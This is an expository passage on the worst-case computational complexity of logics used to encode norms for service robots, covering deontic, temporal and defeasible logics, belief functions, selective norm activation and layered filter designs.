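A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are decidable, but every known method can take exponential time on some instances. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. A linear-time method takes twice as long when the input doubles.

| Formalism | Task | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
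| First-order deontic logic | Decide whether a conclusion follows | Undecidable |
| Standard deontic logic | Decide whether formulas are consistent | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic | Build a deterministic automaton | Doubly exponential size |
| SLEEC rules | Decide whether an obligation follows | coNP-complete |
| Deontic logic over single actions | Decide whether formulas are consistent | NP-complete |
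| Propositional defeasible logic | Find all conclusions | Linear time |
| Belief functions, one norm at a time | Combine people's statements | Linear time |

Church and Turing proved in 1936 that first-order logic, which has "all" and "some", is undecidable (Stenseke, 2023, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*). A deontic logic that includes first-order logic is therefore undecidable too. A prover will eventually find any proof that exists, but it may search forever when there is none. The hospital robots of Bringsjord and colleagues suspend activity when the prover can't settle a question. If a time limit ended the search, they would therefore wait for their overseers rather than act without a proof, though the wait could delay a patient's drug.

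If the number of objects is finite, a designer can replace "all" with one copy of the rule for each combination of objects. Maher treats rules with variables this way. In a ward with 50 people and objects, a rule with three variables becomes 50³ = 125,000 copies. This growth explains why *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives linear complexity for a defeasible logic without variables but exponential complexity for arbitrary theories.

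It isn't clear how much of this expressive power real rules need. *PolicyKG* (2026) uses language models to translate institutional policies into a form software can check. It describes its audit of a real set of policies as the first to test whether first-order deontic logic is enough. The audit covers one kind of policy, and household rules may have a different structure.

Stenseke reports that several modal logics, including K and T, are PSPACE-complete. Standard deontic logic lies between these two and has the same complexity. Adding operators for agency can make reasoning harder still. A fragment of STIT used to build deontic logics is undecidable, although other deontic STIT logics are decidable.

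For temporal logic, much of the computation happens before the robot moves. According to *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), translating a formula into a nondeterministic automaton is exponential, and translating it into a deterministic one is doubly exponential. The cleaning robot's planner needs a deterministic automaton, in which each event leads to exactly one next state, so that it can attach probabilities to the steps. If a formula of length n needed the full 2^(2ⁿ) states, a formula of length 5 would need about 4.3 billion states and one of length 6 about 18 billion billion.

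Most formulas are far from this worst case. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) translates one class of formulas very efficiently. These formulas combine statements that something bad never happens with statements that something good happens at least once. Logicians call this class "obligation", a term unrelated to duty here. It covers 40 of 55 patterns in a well-known collection. The worst-case guarantee is no better, because the doubly exponential lower bound holds even for very simple properties (*How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?*, 2017).

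This fast class leaves out some ordinary norms. "Whenever someone calls, come eventually" is excluded because the robot must be ready to respond again and again without end. Adding a deadline, as in "Whenever someone calls, come within ten steps", brings the norm into the class, since the robot either meets or misses each deadline. Three of the cleaning robot's four norms are in the class. The fourth, about interrupting, would be too if it used the weaker "until" instead of the strong one.

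Propositional defeasible logic is fast because its rules are simple. Each rule's conclusion is a single statement or its negation, so no rule can require a robot to "knock or ring". The logic also can't reason by cases. Suppose one rule requires quiet if a visitor is a patient, and another requires quiet if the visitor is not. If the robot doesn't know which is true, neither rule applies, so the robot has no duty to be quiet. Maher contrasts this logic with default logic, which accepts any logical expression as a fact or in a rule. Even a heavily restricted form of default logic is coNP-hard.

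Engesser and Ciabattoni also limit what their logic can express, allowing an obligation to concern only a single action, state or norm. Ross's puzzle can't arise, because the logic has no obligations with "or". An action can be both obligatory and forbidden without normative explosion. Under certain conditions, finding the best decision becomes a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy some clauses and minimize the total penalty for leaving others unsatisfied. That problem is hard in the worst case, but good solvers exist. The method handles one decision at a time and doesn't plan a sequence of actions. Engesser and Ciabattoni had not yet implemented it.

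Learning norms with belief functions is linear for a different reason. A norm can be obligatory, optional or impermissible, and these three possibilities form only seven non-empty sets. Combining two statements therefore takes at most 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, however many statements the robot has already heard. But the robot must treat each norm separately, so it cannot use evidence about one norm to learn about another. Ten norms considered together would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations of evaluations, and the number of sets of those combinations has more than 17,000 digits.

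Costmaps and language models avoid these logical problems. An extra costmap layer adds roughly one more pass over the affected cells, and a longer prompt takes more computation. Both produce an answer in predictable time, but neither proves that the answer follows from the norms.

Poor worst-case running times also don't rule out the slower logics. Stenseke notes that dynamic logic remains useful for verifying programs even though deciding whether its formulas can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. A designer who checks a set of rules once, before the robot leaves the laboratory, can wait an hour for the result, but a robot can't wait that long when it meets someone in a doorway.

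### Loading only the norms that apply

The usual way to reduce computation is to load only k of the robot's n norms. This helps most with the formalisms that can express the most. Loading a tenth of the norms cuts the time of a linear method to about a tenth, but it saves far more for the cleaning robot's planner, whose work multiplies with each norm. The supervisor for Pac-Man is so fast that it could probably check all of a household's norms without selective loading.

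The danger is that the planner gives no weight to a norm the robot fails to load. If the cleaning robot failed to load its norm against injury, the planner would assign no penalty to injuring someone. The chance of an omission also grows with the number of norms. If ten norms apply and the robot independently misses each with a probability of 5%, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no solid model existed of how people activate norms, so designers can't copy the human method.

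The simplest protection is to keep some norms always active. In the formats that Santos and colleagues describe, a norm without activation conditions always applies. Each such norm takes up part of the budget k in every room, so designers should keep a norm always active only if violating it would be serious and its context is hard to recognize, as with the ban on injuring people.

Checking the finished plan against all prohibitions, as in the design for the library robot, also limits the risk. This takes much less computation than searching for the best plan, and indexing the prohibitions by action would reduce it further. The check detects a forbidden photograph even if the planner never loaded the ban, but it misses an obligation the planner never loaded, because a plan that leaves out reporting an accident contains no action that would trigger the check. Obligations therefore depend more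 than prohibitions on correct activation.

Another protection is to activate a norm whenever its context is possible, not only when it is likely. Suppose a robot's belief interval for being in a washroom is [0.2, 0.7]. It won't load the ban on photographs if it requires a belief of at least 0.5, but it will if it applies that threshold to plausibility, the interval's upper bound. Engesser and Ciabattoni express the same difference in logic. One norm forbids a car to move right if it believes a cyclist is there. Another forbids this if the car can't rule out a cyclist, so it also protects cyclists the car is unsure about.

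This caution suits prohibitions better than obligations, since an obligation applied by mistake makes the robot do something. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's second version, the ban applies unless the car can rule out a cyclist, while the duty to make way applies only if the car can rule out a cyclist and believes an emergency vehicle is coming. If the road beside the car is empty but the car hasn't checked, it blocks the ambulance without violating any norm. A car could avoid the duty indefinitely by never looking to the right. Norms that depend on the robot's beliefs therefore need another norm that requires the robot to gather information.

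### Dividing norms between layers

A robot could represent different norms in different formalisms, using defeasible rules to decide which duties apply, a temporal planner for the few duties that concern sequences, and a costmap for distances. Several systems in the table already combine two methods. In one, for example, a supervisor filters a trained agent's actions.

Batzorig and colleagues survey other designs of this kind. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" blocks or changes the lethal actions of an autonomous weapon if they break the laws of war. A "consequence engine" simulates the results of possible actions before the robot chooses one. A "shield" keeps a learning agent within a formal specification, usually in temporal logic. Their own design is a filter between any existing controller and the motors. It chooses the action u that minimizes

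(u − u₀)² + ηΨ

where u₀ is the action the controller proposed and η sets how strongly the filter enforces norms. Suppose the controller proposes 1.2 meters per second and a norm with weight 1 limits the robot to 0.8 near patients. With η = 0.4, the filter chooses 1.0, which still breaks the limit. It reaches 0.8 only when η is at least 0.8. A graded filter like this suits norms about comfort, while a strict limit needs a shield or a hard constraint.

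Designers can also combine logics within the reasoning layer. Furbach and colleagues found that the normative knowledge in large databases often leads to inconsistencies, so they considered adding defeasible logic to their deontic logic. *PolicyKG* records which rule overrides which, so that a defeasible reasoner could use this information later, but it doesn't resolve exceptions itself.

Layers create a new kind of conflict, in which a norm in one layer can defeat a norm in another without either component detecting it. Suppose the rules require the robot to deliver blood along a 60-meter corridor within 60 seconds. At 1.2 meters per second the trip takes 50 seconds, so the planner approves it. The filter then slows the robot to 0.8 meters per second near patients, who line the whole corridor, and the trip takes 75 seconds. Each component applied its own norm correctly, but neither compared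 the speed limit with the deadline. To prevent this, the filter has to send its limits to the planner before the robot sets off, and one designated component has to decide which norm takes priority.
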